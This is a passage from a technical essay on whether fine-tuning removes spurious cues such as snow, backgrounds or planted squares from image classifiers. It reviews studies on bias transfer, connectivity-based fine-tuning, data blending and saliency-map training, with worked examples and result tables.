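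The slowdown lasts because, on uncorrelated data, the lead on counterexamples (c − s) and the lead on ordinary pictures (c + s) each rise at a rate equal to the probability the model gives the wrong label. The cue weight s is half the difference between the two leads, so it shrinks only as that difference narrows. In the limit of very small steps, halving s from 2 to 1 takes the equivalent of 57 full steps if c starts at 4, and about 2,980 if c starts at 8.

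With only a small share of counterexamples, s stays above zero. If the cue agrees with the label in 95% of pictures, s approaches ½ log(0.95 / 0.05), or about 1.5, while c keeps growing.

The leftover weight may cause no errors while the object is easy to see. With c = 8 and s = 2, the classifier labels every picture in this example correctly. But if a pair of skis lies half buried in sand beside the sea, the core feature might have only a fifth of its usual strength. The skis then add 1.6 points, the water subtracts 2, and the classifier labels the picture "snorkel".

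A large network can also reach a low loss by memorising the exceptions, as Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50 seems to have done with the waterbirds on land. Once the network has fitted those pictures, they produce almost no gradient, so it can continue to depend on the background. Longer training does not always help either, as LaBonte and colleagues found on CelebA.

### What a new head inherits

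The two-weight model leaves out the fact that developers usually discard the old head when they narrow a label set, which also discards the old value of s. If snow had its own feature and never appeared in the target data, the new head's weight on that feature would stay at its small random initial value. Any shortcut that remains after the head is replaced must therefore come from the encoder.

It can do so if a feature mixes the object with the cue. Suppose the encoder computes

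feature = core + 0.5 × cue

and the new head multiplies this by a weight v. The core then has an effective weight of v, and the cue has an effective weight of 0.5v. If v starts at 0 and rises to 6 on pictures without snow or water, the cue's effective weight rises from 0 to 3. The new head has acquired a dependence on snow without ever seeing any.

Full fine-tuning can also change the 0.5 weight on the cue, but in this model that weight gets no gradient when the cue is absent from the target data. If the cue is present and uncorrelated with the label, full fine-tuning shrinks the weight. Head-only fine-tuning can't change the weight, so it can cancel the cue's effect only if the head can use another feature to subtract it.

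*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) generalizes the argument about absent cues. For a linear classifier, the gradient on each picture is the prediction error times the input, so every update is a weighted sum of the target inputs. Any direction that no target picture contains keeps its old weight. With 500 pictures and 2,048 features, each class has at least 1,548 independent directions of this kind.

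Real networks don't follow this exactly. Their layers share filters, so a training step on a snowless picture can change a filter that also responds to snow. A penalty on large weights also shrinks weights that the target data doesn't affect, though often only slightly. In one of Salman and colleagues' experiments, the penalty would have shrunk such a weight by less than 0.1% over about 100 steps.

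### Features that networks learn first

If the cue appears in the target data, its strength in the features also matters. Suppose the cue takes the values +2 and −2 while the core feature takes +1 and −1, and both weights start at zero. The first step changes the cue weight twice as much as the core weight, and each unit of cue weight also has twice the effect on the score. After one step, the cue therefore contributes four times as much to the score as the core feature if it always agrees with the label, or 3.6 times as much if it agrees in only 95% of pictures.

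Hermann and colleagues distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract and use it. In their synthetic data, predictivity is the probability that a feature's sign matches the label. They raised a feature's availability either by amplifying it or by passing the other feature through extra layers of nonlinear transformation, which made the other feature harder to recover.

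A classifier can sensibly make some use of a less reliable feature when the two features are correlated. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with a statistically optimal classifier for the same data, and counted only reliance beyond that classifier's as shortcut bias. When both features had a predictivity of 90%, networks preferred the more available one. With enough amplification, they preferred it even when it was less predictive than the core feature. Deeper networks had a larger bias.

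They found the same preference in a ResNet-18 trained on pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape helped predict the label. Enlarging the circle made the network rely on its colour more, even when the square's colour was a better predictor. Snow often fills most of a ski photograph, so a classifier may similarly rely on it more than on a thin pair of skis.

A new head may not always prefer snow. Hermann and colleagues found that linear models were relatively unbiased, and their theoretical analysis predicts no availability bias in linear networks but does predict one in networks with ReLU units, a common nonlinear component. A head is linear, so given enough counterexamples and training time, it may correct the early advantage in the example above. But the encoder is nonlinear, and its earlier training may have left the core features weak or mixed with cues.

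Core features can be weak in fine-grained bird recognition, for example. Yang, Huang and Wei (2023), in *Concept-wise Fine-tuning Matters in Preventing Negative Transfer*, blurred a photograph except for patches showing the bird's neck and tail, then searched for the pictures with the most similar features. The bird had a dark neck, but the five closest matches had colourful necks, both before and after fine-tuning. A network trained from scratch identified the bird from those patches, while the fine-tuned networks failed. Yang and colleagues think training on ImageNet's coarser labels had done little to develop the encoder's neck features, so fine-tuning relied on other, already well-developed features.

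### Cues that carry over to new labels

Salman and colleagues tested whether a cue learned on one task survives a change of task. They added a yellow square to some of the pictures in ImageNet's 118 dog classes and left the labels unchanged. They then trained ResNet-18s on the altered dataset and fine-tuned them on other datasets whose training pictures had no square.

They measured the share of correctly classified test pictures that a network got wrong after they added the square. A square can also cause errors by covering part of the object, so they compared these networks with ones whose original training pictures had no squares. The networks with the planted cue made more errors across a range of target datasets. The difference was larger after head-only fine-tuning than after full fine-tuning.

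Putting the square on more of the original pictures made the original network more sensitive to it, but had no clear relation to how sensitive the network was after fine-tuning. So the strength of a shortcut before fine-tuning may be a poor guide to how much of it remains.

In other experiments, Salman and colleagues used cues that occur naturally, such as people and gender. Across all their experiments, they found:

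| Cue in the original training | Target data | After head-only fine-tuning | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square on dog pictures | No squares | Remains | Remains, but weaker |
| Yellow square on dog pictures | Squares equally common in all classes | Partly remains | Removed |
| People with dogs but not with cats | Cats and dogs without people | Remains | Remains |
| Men mostly old, women mostly young | Equal numbers of old and young men and women | Remains | Remains |
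| Fence pattern or yellow circle in ImageNet | CIFAR-10, with ten other labels | Remains | Remains |

The results for the square match the model with one mixed feature. When the cue was uncorrelated with the label in the target data, fine-tuning removed the shortcut only if it could change the encoder.

In the experiment with cats and dogs, the target data had 485 pictures of each animal and no people, yet the fine-tuned networks were still highly sensitive to people. Even a network whose original training pictures contained no people was slightly sensitive to them, and Salman and colleagues suspect that other objects in the pictures were responsible. But the effect was larger in the networks first trained on dogs with people, even though the test photographs were the same.

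The results with faces are harder to reconcile with those for the square. The original training set had 4,000 old men, 1,000 young men, 1,000 old women and 4,000 young women. Networks fine-tuned on 2,500 pictures from each group were still more sensitive to gender than networks whose original training set had also been balanced. This was true even with full fine-tuning, which had removed sensitivity to the planted square.

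One possible reason is that unlearning was slow once the network could judge most ages correctly, as in the two-weight example. Gender also affects many facial features that help to estimate age, so it may be harder than a yellow square to separate from the core features. However, *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023) reports that well-chosen target data can correct such a bias.

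The CIFAR-10 experiments come closest to fine-tuning a classifier to fewer labels. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, none of them "chain-link fence" or "tennis ball". Salman and colleagues fine-tuned a standard ImageNet network on CIFAR-10, then laid a fence pattern over the test pictures. The network's predictions shifted heavily towards one class, while the predictions of a network trained only on CIFAR-10 stayed almost evenly spread across the classes. A circular yellow shape had a similar effect, and the fence pattern also affected networks fine-tuned to recognise birds, flowers, food and scenes.

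In ImageNet, though, a fence pattern is part of what the label "chain-link fence" means, so it isn't a spurious cue for that label. It became spurious when fine-tuning connected it to an unrelated class. The experiment shows that a sensitivity learned in the original training can cause new errors after the corresponding label is removed. It doesn't show that the new network relies on the pattern for the same reason as the old one.

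The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the network. Salman and colleagues repeated the yellow-square test on CIFAR-10 with several other architectures. The shortcut carried over in all of them after head-only fine-tuning, but after full fine-tuning they were all less sensitive to the square than ResNet-18. The main experiments may therefore overstate how much of the shortcut usually remains after full fine-tuning.

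Yang and colleagues give an example with bird feeders, the cue that Neuhaus and colleagues found in ImageNet's hummingbird pictures. They took a photograph from the bird dataset CUB and blurred everything except two patches showing the bird's head and tail. The bird was correctly identified by all three networks they tested: one trained from scratch on CUB, one with a new classification head, and one fully fine-tuned. When they also revealed a patch with a feeder, only the network trained from scratch still gave the right answer. Yang and colleagues attribute the other two networks' errors to feeders that appear with another bird class in ImageNet.

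This is one picture, chosen as an illustration. The network trained from scratch was right and the fine-tuned network was wrong on 3.08% of the CUB test pictures. The share due to old cues is probably smaller, because any two separately trained networks will disagree on some pictures, and weak core features could account for other cases.

### Removing the cue from the target data

A developer might try to remove a shortcut by leaving every picture that contains the cue out of the fine-tuning data. Xue, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Eliminating Spurious Correlations from Pre-trained Models via Data Mixing*, prove that this can't work in a linear model. They assume that the cue has its own input, that this input is 0 in all the fine-tuning data, and that the developer trains the model by gradient descent on squared error. Under these assumptions, fine-tuning never changes the cue's weight.

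They propose adding the cue to the other classes instead. For example, if flames appear only with lighters, the developer blends pictures of lit lighters into pictures of everything else:

new picture = (1 − m) × original picture + m × picture of a lit lighter

Here m sets the strength of the blend, and the blended picture keeps the original's label. A flame then no longer distinguishes lighters from other objects. Xue and colleagues prove that, in their linear model, the cue's weight approaches zero as training continues.

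The theorem describes training without a time limit, and squared error also makes a shortcut easier to unlearn than it is for most classifiers. In the earlier two-weight example, the average squared error on uncorrelated data would be (c − 1)² + s². Its gradient with respect to s is 2s, regardless of c. With cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to s almost vanishes once the core weight c is large.

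Xue and colleagues also tested their method on a ResNet-50 that had already trained on ImageNet, including training to withstand adversarial changes. They wanted to remove its reliance on flames for "lighter" and on collars for "Rhodesian ridgeback", a breed of dog. For the lighters, they used 200 pictures per class with likely flames filtered out, plus 180 pictures of lit lighters for blending, and fine-tuned all the layers for five passes. They also tried deep feature reweighting, the method based on balanced pictures. The accuracies were:

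| Fine-tuning | Lighter, no flame | Lighter, flame | Gap | Ridgeback, no collar | Ridgeback, collar | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 76.9% | 63.0 points | 27.4% | 70.2% | 42.8 points |
| Pictures without the cue | 26.4% | 43.6% | 17.2 points | 23.5% | 66.8% | 43.3 points |
| Deep feature reweighting | 23.3% | 45.1% | 21.8 points | 32.7% | 41.0% | 8.3 points |
| Blended pictures | 30.3% | 61.2% | 30.9 points | 38.2% | 72.0% | 33.8 points |

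Training on ridgebacks without collars left the gap almost unchanged, as the linear model predicts. But training on lighters without flames cut the gap by nearly three quarters, which the model doesn't predict. This was mostly because accuracy on lit lighters fell by 33 points, while accuracy on unlit lighters rose by 12.5 points. The filter may have missed some flames, or the changes needed for unlit lighters may also have altered the network's response to flames.

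Xue and colleagues judge the methods by accuracy on the worse of the two groups, and blending does best on this measure for both classes. But it leaves accuracy gaps of 31 and 34 points between the groups, larger than those left by deep feature reweighting. Blending seems to have helped the network recognise these objects in general, without removing most of the difference associated with the cue. The gaps also include any difference in difficulty between the two groups of photographs, so they don't measure reliance on the cue exactly.

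Blending can help when a developer has no counterexamples. In an experiment with online comments, Xue and colleagues removed every non-toxic comment that mentioned Black people from the training data of BERT, a language model. Deep feature reweighting had none of these comments to balance the data with, and left worst-group accuracy at 18.2%. Blending, which supplied artificial examples of the missing combination, raised it to 62.8%.

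The target data can also introduce a new cue while the old one stays. *LEVI* (Roh, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extends Xue and colleagues' argument to this case. If the original training taught a duck classifier to use backgrounds, and most ducks in the target data happen to be white, the fine-tuned network may rely on both background and color. Similarly, a ski classifier could start to use skiers while still using snow. Competing classes that separate one cue from the label may have no effect on the network's use of the other.

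### How far fine-tuning moves a network

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, approach the problem by comparing the weights of a network before and after fine-tuning. They draw a straight line between the two sets of weights:

weights(t) = (1 − t) × old weights + t × new weights, for t from 0 to 1

Each value of t gives a complete network, so Lubana and colleagues can measure its loss. The old and new networks are linearly connected if the loss along the line between them never rises above the linear interpolation of their own losses. Otherwise, there is a barrier between them. The order of the units within a layer is arbitrary, so they also check whether reordering the units removes the barrier.

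Two networks are mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both networks' performance intact. For example, if changing the background increases the loss of one network but not the other, the two are mechanistically dissimilar, even if they do equally well on ordinary pictures.

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that a barrier between two low-loss networks means they are mechanistically dissimilar, but they prove this only for a simple network with one hidden layer. The converse doesn't hold, because two linearly connected networks can still use different cues. Finding no barrier after fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that a shortcut has survived. Testing for the shortcut requires changing the cue in the images and checking whether the predictions change.

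For this, they built datasets with artificial cues. In one, they added a 3 × 3 pixel box to CIFAR-10 pictures, in a position determined by the label. They trained ResNet-18s on data in which 60% to 90% of the pictures had the box, then fine-tuned them on 2,500 pictures without it. They tested each network on pictures with no box, with the box in the position for the correct label, and with the box in a random position. In a fourth test, they kept the box but replaced the picture, and counted the label indicated by the box as correct. A network that ignored the box would score about 10% on this test.

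| Share of original pictures with a box | Fine-tuning method | No box | Correct box | Random box | Picture replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Full, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| 60% | New head only | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| 60% | Connectivity-based | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |
| 90% | Full, medium learning rate | 67.2% | 95.4% | 49.6% | 46.6% |
| 90% | Full, small learning rate | 64.7% | 97.9% | 15.3% | 90.7% |
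| 90% | New head only | 59.3% | 70.7% | 24.6% | 40.7% |
| 90% | Connectivity-based | 67.9% | 72.5% | 68.1% | 13.1% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the networks did reasonably well on pictures without the box, so a developer who tested only on those might think the shortcut had gone. But for the network whose original pictures had the box 60% of the time, accuracy fell from 75.7% to 23.6% when the box appeared in a random position. When the picture was replaced and the box was left intact, its answer matched the box 83.4% of the time.

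Here, the new head trained only on pictures without the box, so nothing in its training data penalised a response to the box. Kirichenko and colleagues' method retrains the head on balanced pictures, where the cue must appear with every label. These results therefore don't show that their method fails.

With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network usually stayed linearly connected to the original and kept using the box. A barrier appeared between the two networks when the rate was large, and the fine-tuned network stopped responding to the box. But Lubana and colleagues warn that large learning rates also tend to distort useful features, so fine-tuning may lose much of its advantage over training from scratch.

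The shortcut also disappeared when every original picture had a box, even with a small learning rate. In that case, the original network had learned to use only the box and couldn't classify pictures without it, so fine-tuning had to change the network substantially. A network that has learned both the object and the cue can do well on the new data with only small changes, which may help the shortcut persist.

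To force a larger change, Lubana and colleagues developed connectivity-based fine-tuning, which minimises the sum of three terms:

1. the cross-entropy loss on pictures without the cue;
2. |1 − L|, where L is the loss on pictures with the cue, measured at a random point on the line between the original and current weights;
3. the average over classes of the squared distance between the class's mean feature vector with the cue and its mean feature vector without it.

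The second term encourages a barrier, and the target of 1 keeps the loss from growing without limit. The third term encourages the network to produce the same features whether or not the cue is present. Lubana and colleagues found that both terms were necessary. A barrier alone only makes the networks differ, and the difference might be unrelated to the box.

The method nearly eliminated the effect of the box on CIFAR-10 but was less successful on CIFAR-100, where the colour and position of the box together indicated one of 100 labels. When 90% of the original pictures had the box, the network scored 28.5% without the box and 72.9% with the correct one. It still followed the box in 46.0% of the replaced pictures. Lubana and colleagues describe the resulting features as completely invariant to cues, but these figures don't fit that description.

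The method also requires the developer to know what the cue is and have pictures both with and without it. The cues were all artificial and easy to separate, the pictures were small, and the networks were ResNet-18 and VGG-13. Larger encoders trained on more varied pictures, such as SigLIP2, may start with better core features and respond differently to the same treatment.

### Fine-tuning as a thin wrapper

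Fine-tuning can also change a model's answers while leaving most of the underlying computation in place. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2024) calls the small added change a "wrapper". Its evidence comes from models that process text and symbols, not from image classifiers.

In one experiment, a small transformer was trained to count letters in strings generated by a formal grammar, then fine-tuned to count the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a. A model that could already count a's could get the right answer on those strings by counting the a's and adding one. This is a shortcut because it fails on strings that don't have exactly one more b than a.

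When the original training had included little practice at counting b's, the fine-tuned model did well only on strings with this relation. When fine-tuning used a small learning rate, Jain and colleagues could restore much of the model's ability to count a's by removing 5 to 15 neurons, which also lowered its accuracy at counting b's. A linear classifier trained on the model's internal activations could still recover the number of a's. The model seems to have kept its old computation, with a few neurons adjusting the result.

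In other experiments, they generated a transformer's weights directly from a program, so that its attention was easy to interpret. After they fine-tuned it with a small learning rate to count b's, the model still attended to the a's, much as Muhumuza and Kalenzi's attention head kept attending to text in the corner of X-rays. A larger learning rate changed the attention pattern, but only when the number of a's didn't predict the number of b's.

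Jain and colleagues also trained small language models to write children's stories, some with a plot twist, and then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. When the fine-tuning data was only filtered to remove twists, the models still wrote them in 69% of stories at the smaller learning rate and 44% at the larger one. This resembles training a classifier on pictures without snow, which gives it no direct reason to stop using snow.

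Another method reduced the share of stories with twists to 12% at the smaller learning rate. But when Jain and colleagues trained the model to write twists again, the share reached 81% after 300 steps. A model whose original training included no twists also started at 12% but reached only 44% after 300 steps. The fine-tuned model had evidently kept something that made twists easier to relearn.

Fine-tuning might similarly mask an image classifier's shortcut, for example by leaving its snow features in place and adding a small correction that cancels them. To test this, a researcher could fine-tune the classifier until editing the snow no longer changes its predictions, then train it again on ordinary ski photographs. If it came to rely on snow again much faster than a comparable network that had never used snow, the fine-tuning probably suppressed the shortcut without removing what produced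 it.

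## When fine-tuning does reduce reliance on a cue

A claim that fine-tuning has removed a shortcut can mean three things, from weakest to strongest:

1. Reliance falls on one test. One kind of edit to the cue, on one set of pictures, changes the predictions less than it did before.
2. Reliance falls across tests, including other edits, other pictures and objects that are hard to see.
3. The encoder loses the information, so nobody could train a new head to detect the cue from the features.

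A network that has lost the information about a cue can't rely on it in any test, but one that shows no reliance in a test may still have that information. A network can even improve on one test while getting worse on another. After balanced training, Moayeri and colleagues' ResNet-50 improved on pictures with the object greyed out but got worse on the noise test. Methods that train only the head, such as deep feature reweighting, leave all the information in place, while connectivity-based fine-tuning tries to remove it.

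Even a network that had lost all information about snow might still not recognise skis, because it could be using the skiers.

### Target data that contradict the cue

*Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* reports some of the most encouraging results. The researchers fine-tuned every layer of ResNet-50s to detect attributes in CelebA portraits, such as earrings or bags under the eyes, and treated gender as the cue. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in the false positive rate, the share of people without the attribute whom the network labels as having it.

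They first checked whether bias carries over from pretraining. They trained one network to classify gender and three others to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces, then fine-tuned all four on 1,024 pictures for each of 11 attributes. For seven attributes, the gender network ended up no more biased than the most biased of the other three. For earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eye bags, it was more biased. Inherited bias was more likely when gender was strongly correlated with the attribute in the target data, and when the attribute was hard to learn compared with gender. Inherited bias also faded as the number of target pictures grew. The gender network and the others became equally biased at about 512 pictures for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags.

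The researchers then changed the make-up of the target data. In the eye-bag experiment, women made up 20% of the people with eye bags in the test set. The researchers raised this share in the fine-tuning data but not in the test set, either by using different pictures or by giving more weight to some of the pictures they had. These are the results for a network pretrained with MoCo, a method that doesn't use labels:

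| Women among people with eye bags | AUC, different pictures | Difference in false positives | AUC, reweighted pictures | Difference in false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

A negative difference means more false positives among men. With ten more women among every hundred people with eye bags, the difference shrank by about 40% with no visible drop in AUC. With twenty more, it nearly disappeared, but AUC fell by 0.03. Some of that drop is unavoidable because gender still predicts eye bags in the test set, so a network that stops using gender loses a useful cue.

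The two-weight classifier from the previous section suggests why a modest change has such a large effect. Its cue weight approaches ½ log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of pictures in which the cue agrees with the label. The weight is 0.69 when the share is 80%, 0.42 when it is 70% and 0.20 when it is 60%. Lowering the share from 80% to 70% therefore reduces the weight by 39%, and lowering it from 80% to 60% reduces the weight by 71%. The false-positive difference fell by 41% and 89%, respectively. The comparison is rough because the model assumes the same correlation for people with and without eye bags, and a false positive rate isn't a weight.

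The results were similar for objects in COCO, a collection of photographs of ordinary scenes. The researchers made chairs more common in pictures of men. Changing the share of women from 20% to 40% reduced one network's false-positive difference from −0.024 to −0.002 and left its AUC at 0.84. But the difference was small to begin with, and the trends on COCO were less regular. On CelebA, the researchers needed larger changes when they had only 128 target pictures.

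These experiments show lower reliance on gender, measured with one kind of test that compares different men and women rather than two versions of the same face. The features may still encode gender.

### Why some studies found persistence and others didn't

Salman and colleagues found that biases often survived fine-tuning. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* suggests this happened because they froze some of the network's layers. That explanation fits their experiment with a yellow square, in which full fine-tuning removed the model's reliance on the square when squares were equally common in all classes. But it doesn't explain why, in their experiment on age, sensitivity to gender survived full fine-tuning on a balanced set of faces.

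The choice of attribute may better explain the age experiment. The CelebA study left out the attribute "Young" because youth looks different in men and women, whereas Salman and colleagues' networks predicted age.

In several of Salman and colleagues' other experiments, the target data lacked the cue instead of contradicting it. But CelebA labels the person in every picture male or female, so every woman with eye bags is a counterexample to the rule that eye bags go with men. To weaken the link between skis and snow, a developer should therefore add pictures of skis on grass and snorkels on snow, not just delete the snowy pictures.

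### Dataset size and associations in the features

More target data doesn't always weaken an old bias. The CelebA researchers fine-tuned networks on the half of COCO in which objects were most strongly correlated with gender. Increasing the data from 1,000 to 10,000 pictures widened the difference between networks with and without gender pretraining. The researchers suggest that the correlation was useful enough for the network to keep learning it.

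Ranjit, Ray and colleagues (2023), in *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning*, compared fine-tuning on COCO, with over 200,000 labelled pictures, and on Open Images, with over 9 million. They measured the features themselves, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction. For example, they compared pictures of a surfboard alone with pictures of a man with a surfboard, then with pictures of a woman with one. They ranked such pairs by similarity before and after fine-tuning, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A score of 1 means that fine-tuning left the ranking unchanged:

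| Network | Fine-tuned on COCO | Fine-tuned on Open Images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| CLIP | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| ResNet-50 pretrained with SimCLR | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50 pretrained with MoCo | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Ranjit and colleagues conclude that networks keep more of their old biases after fine-tuning on the smaller dataset. The conclusion holds for five of the six networks on one score, but for only four on a second score, which is based on how similar pictures of the same class are to one another.

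But the two datasets differ in their pictures and labels as well as their size, and Ranjit and colleagues tested each network on pictures from the dataset they had fine-tuned it on. The score also doesn't measure how strong the associations are. If fine-tuning halved every similarity, the ranking would stay the same and the score would still be 1.

Another of their tests gives a positive result when the features place men closer to a particular kind of object and women closer to fashion accessories. After fine-tuning on Open Images, the MoCo network's result for surfboards fell from 0.44 to −0.12, but its result for cars barely changed (0.45 to 0.43). An ordinary ResNet-50 had no statistically significant association between men and cars before fine-tuning (0.11) and a clear one afterwards (0.37). The same training can thus remove one association with gender from the features while preserving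 or creating another. These tests measure what the features encode, so they don't show how much any prediction relied on gender.

### Retraining the head on pictures with weak cues

*Spuriosity Rankings* reduced reliance on spurious cues by training on the pictures in each class that show the class's usual cues least. This is surprising if leaving a cue out of the target data doesn't correct a shortcut.

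The method uses features that paid workers had labelled spurious for a class. For each picture, it standardises each feature's activation within the class and averages the results. This average, called spuriosity, is high for an otter in water and low for an otter on land. The study measures a network's bias as its accuracy on the ten validation pictures with the highest spuriosity in each class minus its accuracy on the ten with the lowest. All 89 networks in the study did worse on the low-spuriosity pictures, by 10 to 30 points.

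The researchers then continued training the existing heads of five of the networks on the 100 lowest-ranked training pictures from each of 357 classes. The gap shrank by 10 to 20 points, to below 5, while accuracy on the whole validation set fell by 1 to 3 points. Training on 100 random pictures from each of the same classes didn't close the gap, so the choice of pictures mattered.

One likely reason is that a cue missing from one class can still appear in others. In the study, a feature that responds to flowers is spurious for "monarch butterfly" but core for "daisy". If the training data leaves out butterflies on flowers but includes daisies, each daisy still lowers the weight that connects flowers to "monarch butterfly". Of the spurious features in the study, 63.8% were core for some other class. Narrowing the label set can remove this correction. If a developer keeps the butterflies and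 drops the daisies, training on butterflies without flowers may no longer be enough for the model to unlearn the cue.

There are three reasons for some caution about the size of the improvement. The researchers stopped training once the gap fell below 5 points, so the final figure partly reflects their stopping rule. They also used the same features to choose the training pictures and the test pictures, so a cue that those features miss would not affect either choice. Finally, the gap is an average over classes, some of which started with negative gaps, so an average near zero can hide positive and negative gaps that cancel out. For "car wheel", for example, accuracy was 54.2 points lower on high-ranked pictures, because a picture that shows most of a car looks like one of ImageNet's car classes.

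The test used unedited photographs, and an otter on land may differ from an otter in water in more than its background. The results therefore show that the classifier relied less on the background in one test, which closely resembles the training. The encoder never changed, so it still encodes the water.

### Training a network to produce better saliency maps

Another approach is to penalise a network during fine-tuning when its saliency map falls on the background. Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, did this with three pictures from each of 500 ImageNet classes, or 1,500 in all. Each picture had a mask that marked the object. They fine-tuned vision transformers to minimise

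loss = 0.8 × (2B + 0.3F) + 0.2C

B measures how much the map highlights the background, and F measures how far it falls short of highlighting the whole object. C is the cross-entropy loss computed with the network's own top prediction in place of the true label. C keeps the network from producing good maps at the expense of its predictions.

The table gives the accuracy of ViT-B before and after this training, and after the same training without B:

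| Test set | Original | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned without B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 81.5% | 80.3% | 81.5% |
| ImageNet-A | 16.0% | 24.1% | 19.1% |
| ObjectNet | 35.1% | 42.2% | 39.7% |
| SI-Score, rotated objects | 39.1% | 46.2% | 42.3% |

ImageNet-A contains photographs that standard ImageNet networks misclassify. ObjectNet shows objects at unusual angles and against varied backgrounds, and SI-Score varies an object's position, size or angle in artificial pictures. Average accuracy over seven networks rose by 5.8 points on ImageNet-A and 5.0 on ObjectNet, and fell by 0.8 on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

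Chefer and colleagues left 500 classes out of fine-tuning, and these improved on the harder test sets by about as much as the classes they used. The training therefore changed something more general than the cues for particular classes. Masks from an automatic program worked about as well as masks drawn by people, so the method doesn't need much manual work.

Fine-tuning improved accuracy on new pictures as well as the maps. But none of the tests changes only the background. SI-Score changes the object, and ObjectNet changes the background along with the angle and viewpoint, so a network could improve on ObjectNet by recognising objects better from odd angles. The last column of the table gives this explanation some support. Without the penalty for highlighting the background, ViT-B still gained 4.6 of the 7.1 points on ObjectNet, but only 3.1 of the 8.1 points on ImageNet-A, where the penalty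 mattered more.

The maps matched the objects better after fine-tuning. For ViT-B, the average overlap with human-drawn outlines rose from 58.3% to 65.8%. This is weak evidence of lower reliance, because the training directly rewarded that match. Wang and Lu's experiments showed that background information can reach the prediction through the positions the object occupies.

### Masks for parts of the object

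Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, replaced the mask of the whole object with masks of meaningful parts, such as a bird's beak and wings. A language model proposes the parts for each class and an automatic segmentation program finds them in the pictures. The researchers again used three pictures from each of 500 classes, and tested four networks. The average changes in accuracy were:

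| Test set | Classes used in fine-tuning | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | +0.38 points | +0.35 points |
| ImageNet-A | +7.31 points | +7.98 points |
| ObjectNet | +6.06 points | +6.49 points |
| ImageNet-R (art, cartoons, sculptures) | +4.45 points | +2.52 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +2.38 points | +0.83 points |

On ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, the other classes gained slightly more than those used in fine-tuning. On drawings and other renditions, they gained about half as much or less.

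Most of the benefit doesn't seem to depend on using masks of parts rather than whole objects. In a direct comparison, ViT-B's accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 16.1% to 26.1% with masks of parts, and to 24.1% with masks of whole objects. The paper's other ImageNet-A results for ViT-B with masks of parts range from 24.1% to 27.8%, so a two-point difference may not mean much. Masks of parts had a clearer advantage on ordinary ImageNet pictures, where accuracy rose by one point with them and fell by one with masks of whole objects.

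The masks can also cover things outside the object. Elisha and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a branch can help identify a lorikeet and water can help identify a duck. But water is a spurious cue for "duck" in the sense used here. If the language model proposed "snow" for the class "ski", training would reward the network for using snow.

Like Chefer and colleagues, Elisha and colleagues report better maps and higher accuracy on several shifted test sets, but no test with paired backgrounds. The results across tests are consistent with lower reliance on backgrounds but don't measure it. The gains on the other classes also don't show that the method does more than replace one set of cues with another, although Elisha and colleagues argue that they do. A network could start to rely on a new cue, such as texture, in all classes at once, and ruling this out would require a test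 of that cue.

### When one shortcut replaces another

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, by Li, Evtimov and colleagues, introduced the UrbanCars benchmark to study this problem. Wang and Lu also used it. Each picture shows a car and another object against a background, and the network has to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, 95% of urban cars appear in a street scene and 95% appear next to something like a fire hydrant. The corresponding cues for country cars include forest roads and cows. The background and object vary independently within each kind of car, so both are typical of the car in 90.25% of the pictures, and neither is typical in 0.25%.

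Worst-group accuracy can miss a switch from one cue to the other, as in this invented example:

| Group | Share of training pictures | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues typical | 90.25% | 97% | 97% |
| Unusual background | 4.75% | 75% | 93% |
| Unusual object beside the car | 4.75% | 92% | 74% |
| Both cues unusual | 0.25% | 60% | 60% |
| **Weighted average** | | **95.6%** | **95.6%** |

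Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy stay the same, although the network now relies on a different shortcut. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the accuracy of each of the last three groups from the weighted average and report the three gaps separately. Here, the gap for the background falls from 20.6 points to 2.6, and the gap for the other object rises from 3.6 to 21.6.

Adding a second cue to the two-weight classifier shows how this might happen. Suppose the core feature and both cues each contribute 1 point to the correct label's score in a typical picture. The wrong label then has a probability of 4.7%. If balanced data removes the background's contribution, that probability rises to 11.9%, and the training step on such a picture becomes 2.5 times as large. The larger step strengthens the remaining cue's weight as much as the core weight.

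Cues that always appear together make the problem worse. If snow never appears without skiers, or skiers without snow, the loss depends only on the sum of their two weights. Suppressing the snow weight then lets the skier weight grow until the sum returns to its earlier value.

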